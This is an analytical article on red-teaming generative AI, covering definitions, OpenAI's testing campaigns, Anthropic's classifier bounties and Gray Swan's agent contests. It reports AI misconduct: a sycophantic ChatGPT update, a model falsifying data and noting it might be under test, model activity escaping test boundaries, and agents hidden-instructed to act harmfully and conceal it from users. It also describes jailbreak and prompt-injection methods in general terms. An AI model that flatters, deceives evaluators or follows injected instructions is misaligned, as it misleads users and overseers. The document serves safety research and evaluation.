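# Red-teaming of generative AI by developers and outside experts: practice, disclosure and the case for a mandate

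## What red-teaming of generative AI is

Red-teaming of generative AI is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI model, or in a product built on one, before they hurt anyone. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. Red-teamers act as an adversary or a careless user would. They might try to talk a chatbot into helping with a crime or revealing someone's private data, or use it as a tired, inattentive person would and see what goes wrong. Developers, the companies that train and offer these models, commonly red-team before a release and describe some of the results in a public document called a system card.

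### From war games to chatbots

The name goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed and the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this use of red to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems.

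Red-teaming suited computer security well because it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2025 that cyber red-teamers usually try to gain unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target. Success is harder to define for chatbots, which can fail without anyone breaking in. A chatbot might recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, and most people would call that a failure worth finding.

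The meaning of the term has broadened. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, uses it for testing that looks for security holes, discriminatory results or harmful outputs. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about the term in *What is Red Teaming?* and offered its own broad definition. CSET notes that some practitioners no longer think red-teaming requires an adversary.

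In another respect, the term's meaning narrowed. Military red teams questioned plans and assumptions, including whether a plan was any good. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams mostly attack existing models, and so miss faults in the wider system or in the decision to build it. This is fair as history, but it is less clear that it counts against testing models, since a company that has thought hard about its plans still needs someone to attack the models it builds.

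### The 2023 definition and its gaps

The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Dedicated teams "most often" carry it out, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour or risks of misuse.

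Those two hedges make the controlled environment, the developer's collaboration, the dedicated team and the adversarial methods optional, so the definition strictly requires only that the testing have some structure and look for flaws. The same order defines an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI. Taken literally, these definitions would count an office worker who tests a spam filter against a checklist as red-teaming. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, pointed out that the order used the term to cover many kinds of test and did not mention independent researchers.

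In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) think loose appeals to the practice verge on "security theater". They list what a regulator would still need to know: which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, and what other tests a model needs. The definition doesn't cover any of this. A company that gave three employees an afternoon and one that gave fifty specialists six months could both truthfully say they had red-teamed their models.

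### One request, four kinds of test

A single request can illustrate how red-teaming differs from the three activities that people most often confuse with it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help break into a hospital's computer network.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. The tester puts the hospital request to the model word for word, along with perhaps several hundred others, and counts the refusals. Every model gets the same questions, which makes comparison easy. A red-teamer starts from the same request but doesn't stop at the first refusal. The red-teamer adapts to each answer, looking for a jailbreak: an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. (Safeguards are whatever a developer puts in the way of harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters or the monitoring of accounts.)

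A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when it attempts a task rather than refusing. The tester works around refusals or uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse, sets up a mock hospital network in a laboratory, and sees how far the model gets. A related design measures what the model adds to human ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to do this with randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI and compare how the groups perform.

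An audit, in the narrow sense, checks whether a company followed its stated procedures, so an auditor might never prompt the model. If the developer has promised to test whether its model helps with hacking before every release, the auditor asks for the records, compares the test and release dates, and finds out whether the person who approved the release had seen the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their audits would verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, with access to confidential information, and could therefore include some red-teaming.

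These activities can produce different results for the same model. The model might refuse a benchmark question every time, comply with a patient red-teamer, and still lack the skill to break into any network, while its developer has skipped a test it promised to run. A red-team success is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending once harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely comparing that content with what a motivated person could have produced using a web search.

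CSET makes the standard point that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. When testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model gives forbidden help once in every hundred requests. The chance that 300 independent requests all come back clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so 300 clean results are decent evidence that the true rate is lower. For a harm that occurs once in a million requests, the same assurance takes about three million requests.

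Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for frequent harms, finding no failures on a benchmark of modest size can outweigh a single reproduced failure. For rare catastrophic harms, the eight sets of tests that Kaur examined are several orders of magnitude too small to support such a conclusion. The same reasoning applies to red-teaming itself. A procedure is informative only if its result would differ between a safe model and an unsafe one, so an attack that works on every model can't be used to distinguish them.

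In practice the categories overlap. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its models could help someone cause biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum presents this as red-teaming. By the definitions above it was largely a capability evaluation, because Anthropic taught the experts to get past the safeguards so that they could find out what information the models could provide.

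### The choices in any test

People or software can write the prompts used to attack a model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a typical automated set-up with three parts: one model writes the attacks, the target model answers, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. Automation can produce a large volume of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in an early Google DeepMind experiment, automated methods generated about 500,000 opening questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot version of the company's Gopher model. However, the judge model catches only the kinds of failure it can recognise. Human testers can notice problems nobody thought to look for, but they don't always do so. Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers came easily. Many teams therefore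 have people write the first examples and use software to generate more from them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this starts to blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking.

Red-teamers may be the developer's staff or outsiders. Staff can start early and see trade secrets. Outsiders bring knowledge of subjects, such as regional politics or medicine, that the company may lack, and they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The term "outsider" covers contractors paid by the developer, invited academics and strangers with ordinary accounts. Of these, contractors have the most to lose by annoying the developer.

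Red teams may attack the bare model or the finished product. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists first probed the bare GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's added protections, to learn what could go wrong. More than 50 later attacked Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the protections in place. They had a list of risks from the first exercise and still found new ones, which a test of the bare model alone would have missed. Testing only the product, however, reveals little about what would happen if its filters failed.

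Access matters just as much. A tester with public access sees what a customer sees. Deeper access might include a version without safeguards, the model's internal workings, its training records, or interviews with the staff who built it. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments today rely on public products and public information. If a tester with only that access finds nothing, the model may be safe, or a filter may just be blocking its harmful outputs.

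The timing of red-teaming involves a trade-off. Before release, the developer can still change the model easily, and no member of the public has yet been harmed. But a pre-release version may lack some of the protections in the released product, such as systems that detect abuse and close accounts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that only a test after release fully represents the safety of the product in use, but by then people are already using it. Developers also keep adjusting models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues judge that this can make an accurate assessment misleading within days or weeks.

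### Is existing practice enough?

Leading developers already test their models, bring in outsiders and publish system cards, largely without a law requiring it. One could conclude that existing practice is enough and no mandate is needed, meaning a legal duty to test, to admit outside testers or to publish results, with a penalty for breach. Current US federal policy fits that conclusion. President Trump's 2026 order on AI safety relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing".

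"Suffices" is too vague to check until it is divided into four questions, about coverage, quality, consequence and visibility. Strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. Excellent tests at five companies, for example, do not protect the customers of a sixth that runs none. A bad answer does not by itself justify a mandate, because a company required by law to run a test may still run a poor one.

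Coverage refers to whether all the relevant developers are tested. A voluntary system covers only those who volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of Executive Order 14409, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for including models are too narrow. Brundage and colleagues add a concern about incentives, since careful companies bear the burden of scrutiny while the public remains exposed to risks from the least careful ones.

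The quality of red-teaming depends on the testers' access, time, skill and independence, and on what they look for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. Published figures are a poor guide to quality. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated scoring rule. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try, a team that allows one try per request will report about 1 per cent, and a team that allows a hundred tries and counts any success will report about 63 per cent. The choice of judge can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge scored the same attack at 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against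 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored it at 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order of the two models.

Even an excellent test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. A developer that learns of a flaw can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release, or do nothing. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers then addressed before release. They also describe pressure on companies' own safety teams to approve models in time for a launch date. It is hard to tell whether an outside test led to a fix, because the company may have been planning to make it anyway.

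Red-teaming exercises also differ in how much outsiders can check. Feffer and colleagues examined six and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they uncovered. The organisers of one of those three released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers have decent reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a successful attack also shows others how to repeat it. But secrecy about methods can also hide a short or narrow test, or an unwelcome result that the developer left out, and a reader who has only the system card cannot tell which of these, if any, has happened.

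## OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to attack its models since early 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. A white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, written from inside the company, describes how OpenAI designs these campaigns. It is good evidence of what OpenAI intends to do, but weaker evidence of what it does when a launch date is close.

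### How OpenAI designs a campaign

Before recruiting outside testers, OpenAI's staff review early test results, problems with earlier models and the ways people will probably use the new one. They then form hypotheses about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause it, and recruit people with matching expertise. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3 they focused more on misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Recruits can add to the list of risks once they begin, but OpenAI is unlikely to invite a specialist in a danger that nobody there has thought of.

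In 2023 OpenAI set up a standing pool of external red-teamers, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. It invited applications in 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety. It looked for people with expertise, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical ability. OpenAI pays members for each project and chooses whom to call on, sometimes for as little as five hours a year. Members work under non-disclosure agreements that may last indefinitely. OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red-team findings, but a member who thinks the company has played down a finding in a system card may not be free to object in public.

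Next, staff decide which version of the model the testers will see. A very early version, without safeguards, can show what the model is able to do when it hasn't been trained to refuse. But it is clumsy to use, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may understate the finished model's abilities. Testers can attack trained refusals and the filters around the model only once engineers have added them. Findings from an early version may also be out of date by launch, because later training adds abilities as well as safeguards.

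OpenAI gives testers access to its models in several ways. A programming interface lets them run scripts that send prompts in bulk, while the ordinary ChatGPT screen lets them use the model as a customer would. OpenAI has also used special platforms that show several answers to one prompt side by side, with questions for testers to answer. The choice of screen affects what testers find, because people explore more freely in a chat window than in a form designed for labelling data. The written instructions also affect what they find. OpenAI may tell testers about the model's known strengths and weaknesses, the safeguards in place and the risks to concentrate on, or it may leave the instructions open when it wants unexpected findings.

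Testers usually record each finding in a set format: the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. This works well for a single bad answer but less well for a long conversation that slowly goes wrong or a task in which the model operates other software. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the format will have to change. OpenAI's staff then compare each finding with the company's rules for its models. If no rule covers it, they write one or change what they want the model to do. The company decides what is safe, even if testers disagree.

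Human testers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses their prompts as seeds for tests that software can repeat on every later model. For DALL·E 3, testers with an open brief found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used GPT-4 to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each one before generating an image. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects departures from the approved voice.

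A test made this way covers only what somebody has already found. It also becomes less useful if the developer trains against it, because the model may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model not used in training, which is a sensible partial remedy.

Ahmad and colleagues admit to six limits:

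- Findings go out of date as the model changes.
- Campaigns cost time and money that smaller developers may not have.
- Testers immerse themselves in harmful material, and some may suffer for it.
- A successful attack is dangerous knowledge in the wrong hands.
- Testers with research or business interests of their own get an early look at a valuable product.
- As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

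The shortage of qualified judges is already visible. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 per cent on a virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. Outside testing also carries a risk missing from the list, which is that model activity can spread beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that this had happened during cyber tests at two partners.

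In OpenAI's own paper, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability". None of the four steps they list for a campaign specifies how serious a finding must be to stop a launch.

### The GPT-4 campaign

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They worked in rounds, first on early versions and later on versions with safeguards under development.

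The campaign led OpenAI to collect extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests for help synthesising dangerous chemicals. It also led to new tests. Ahmad and colleagues report that after testers discovered GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt a passage and another recover it.

### From counting experts to counting chip-hours

OpenAI paid more than 100 outside experts to test GPT-4o in 2024, according to ConductAtlas' *External Red Teaming Disclosure*, a summary for consumers. ConductAtlas adds that OpenAI had not fully resolved some of the weaknesses the experts found when it released the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o states that the testers came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that, later that year, outside testers tried jailbreaks on the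 o1 models, asked them for help in planning attacks, and examined their use in the natural sciences and AI research.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, reported a spokesperson's estimate that staff and outsiders had together spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model, roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At least three groups of researchers nevertheless said they had jailbroken it.

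By 2026 OpenAI was reporting how much computing time it used for automated red-teaming. For GPT-5.6, the total was more than 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. A GPU-hour here is an hour's work by one Nvidia A100 chip, so the search would have taken a single chip about 80 years. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure does not mean that OpenAI searched less, because it covers only one measured portion of the work and excludes the computing that the attacking models used.

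Neither number measures quality. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated attackers tend to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that fail. The method it published that year rewards an attacker for variety as well as success, which should help, but a program can produce very varied attacks and still miss the one a person would try.

### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so a jailbreak would have been very valuable to a criminal.

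Four private red-teaming organisations looked for a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, and none found one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give forbidden help and leave it competent enough to be useful, since some jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse at its task. The testers had more access than a customer, because the testing interface showed them the stage at which a safeguard had blocked an attempt.

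The four organisations found no serious jailbreak, which is a good result but hard to interpret. OpenAI's account does not name them, and it omits the number of testers, the hours they spent and any lesser jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company took measures against them. Much of that in-house work drew on the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders ordinarily cannot see. The four organisations' result is therefore some evidence that a serious jailbreak is hard to find from outside, but much weaker evidence that none existed. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, so this arrangement appears to be becoming routine.

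OpenAI published more about the specialists it did name, including some unfavourable results. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tested Astra against prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Given 15 tries per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. On OpenAI's own test of the same weakness, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, a figure that on its own would suggest the problem was nearly solved. Gray Swan's attacks, which it had selected from its contests, were probably harder. The extra tries do not explain the gap, because if each of 15 independent tries had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time.

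SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's ability to attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor solved 34.

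Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it might be under test. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that conclusion in its own system card.

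OpenAI's system cards now include far more about specialist tests than the GPT-4 and GPT-4o cards did, but less about the people who try to break the safeguards. OpenAI also keeps a log of corrections. Within three weeks of Astra's release, it had revised the card's alignment chapter to stress the limits of the evidence and replaced health scores that came from a misconfigured test. But the safeguards chapter is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI's leaders relied on the internal version when they judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), written for GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards, so readers have to consult those cards for the details.

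### A finding and a fix in GPT-6.2 Astra

The next release provides the clearest recent case of an outside finding with a visible effect. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio put these requests to an early version with the biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. It refused 2.1 per cent of them, whereas earlier models had refused them all.

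On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions. With the filters off, the new version refused all the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The fault never reached the public in this form, because every version with full safeguards blocked the requests. The fix still mattered because the model's own refusals are all that remains if the filters fail or OpenAI switches them off for trusted customers.

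The order of events suggests that the outside test caused the repair, and SecureBio says the updated version came after its interim report. But OpenAI may also have noticed a similar problem itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted the refusals of both new models after noticing that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Outsiders can follow this case more closely than most because OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release, and SecureBio, which kept control of its methods, published its own account with a full technical report 15 days later.

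The finding was easy to act on because it included a number, a comparison with earlier models and a benchmark for checking whether the fix worked. OpenAI had received a warning a year and a half earlier that included none of these.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised whatever they said, and three days after the release OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The company later acknowledged that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts.

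OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. The new version had done well in automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some of the company's expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each model before launch, had said that it felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the model because of the good test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

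The user trial was a particularly poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to pass a flattering one. The trial's good result was therefore no reason to think the model was free of this fault.

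OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would build tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. After a security incident in July 2026, it required its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely, according to OpenAI's Astra card.

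The testers who noticed something in April 2025 were employees. Recruited outsiders might have stated the problem more bluntly, but they would have had even less power to delay the release. Under the procedure that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a finding starts with an impression such as "it feels off", and someone then has to work out what is wrong and build a test for it, which takes time.

### Days instead of months

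It was already in dispute whether testers still get that time. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, 2025) reported, citing people familiar with the testing, that the company had been giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. Her sources said that testers of GPT-4 had had six months, and one recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week.

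OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reply is partly reasonable. Software can rerun an old test in hours, and a team that knows the previous model can build on that knowledge. SecureBio needed only four days to catch the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because it had a benchmark ready. Automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, and dangers of this kind took two months to surface in GPT-4. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the complaint did not end in 2025, and Apollo itself cited the short period as a reason to discount its result.

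One way to avoid the deadline is to stop tying the work to launches. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has an arrangement with OpenAI for ongoing testing of the company's biological safeguards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran their own safety tests on each other's systems. They published the results in August in paired reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company worked through the other's programming interface, and both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests would reach the models themselves.

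Anthropic found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It also saw some sycophancy in every model from either company except o3. GPT-4o still showed it some weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update.

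OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but got more of them wrong, and which behaviour is safer depends on how people use the answers.

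A rival brings skill, its own tests and no wish to be hired again, a combination most contractors cannot offer. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, but publishing side by side may have restrained that interest, since each company knew the other was about to report on it. The exercise could not stop a release, because every model in it was already on the market. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

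## Paid contests to break safeguards

OpenAI chose the organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra. A developer can instead run a contest that attackers choose to enter, offering money to whoever breaks a safeguard. The organiser sets a target, a winning condition and a prize, and pays mainly for success. Some contests are open to everyone, while others admit only people the organiser has approved. A bug bounty is a looser version in which a company pays for each flaw people report.

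Paid contests are attractive mainly because hundreds of people will try ideas that would not occur to a small hired team. The organiser also pays little for the ideas that fail.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic has run a series of contests to break its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for Claude models. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permitted explanations of high-school chemistry but forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers, and Anthropic trained the filters on these.

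To test a prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure based partly on their own reports.

Entrants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full $15,000, they needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got all ten answered. An answer counted if another language model judged that it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic told entrants how the system worked. For most of the contest, it also told them which of their answers had passed and then let them try once more.

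Nobody won the full prize. Of 113 reports, nine showed more than six questions answered in at least half the detail, and none showed more than five answered in full detail. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by the winning condition because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the condition because a novice would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. That reasoning applies less to a trained chemist who is stuck on one step.

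The robust prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have released it. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But the bounty's entrants had not attacked that version, so their thousands of hours of failed attacks are evidence only of the prototype's robustness.

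One entrant appeared to have won, but a software error had let the model keep writing briefly after the filter flagged its answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifier. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, although a real attacker could still have benefited from the error. Sharma and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring entrants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking, so some "successful" answers were probably less useful than their scores indicated.

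### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the classifiers. This time entrants faced eight successive levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's research web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats.

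Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told entrants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. A criminal, however, would have more than a week to find a way through.

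### Later rounds

Anthropic continued the bounty in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025), and later raised the maximum to $35,000. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four successive designs. Further testing had exposed two kinds of attack that the original pair of filters missed, and Anthropic responded with a filter that reads each answer together with the request.

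In the table, a serious find is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. The computing figures are relative to the first design, which equals 100.

| Design | Attempts | Serious finds | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
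| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If testers found serious flaws at the same rate as in the first design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between rounds, so the results are not strictly comparable.

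Results of zero also need careful interpretation. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A contest tests a filter only while it is switched on, so a prize for breaking Anthropic's classifiers would not have revealed the 11-month gap described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin reported that the company had disclosed the gap in its own risk report.

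### Gray Swan's contests for AI agents

Gray Swan, the company whose automated attacks OpenAI used on Astra, also runs open contests in which entrants try to make AI agents misuse tools or break rules. For example, entrants had to make one agent with access to medical records disclose another patient's file.

The largest contest for which Gray Swan has published full results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios and 22 models, some of them unreleased. The tools were simulated, and Gray Swan hid the models' names. Software judged the entries first, and entrants could appeal to human experts at AISI. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and prizes totalled $171,800.

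More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of scenario. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of user sessions, but a session could contain many attempts, and only about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Prompt injections hidden in outside material worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. This is worrying because reading outside material is much of what an agent is for.

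Gray Swan ran a smaller contest in late 2025 that focused on hidden instructions and was harder to win, because the agent had to both take the harmful action and conceal it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for $40,000 made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

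These rates do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Entrants could see the conversation they were trying to hijack, which real attackers usually cannot. Gray Swan had also asked some developers to turn off their filters, so the contest tested some models with less protection than a customer would have.

Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a newer three-week bounty for attacks on agents as deployed by companies. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported an October relaunch with $300,000 in prizes.

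### What a run of failures can prove

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate of about 3/*N*. After 3,000 straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent.

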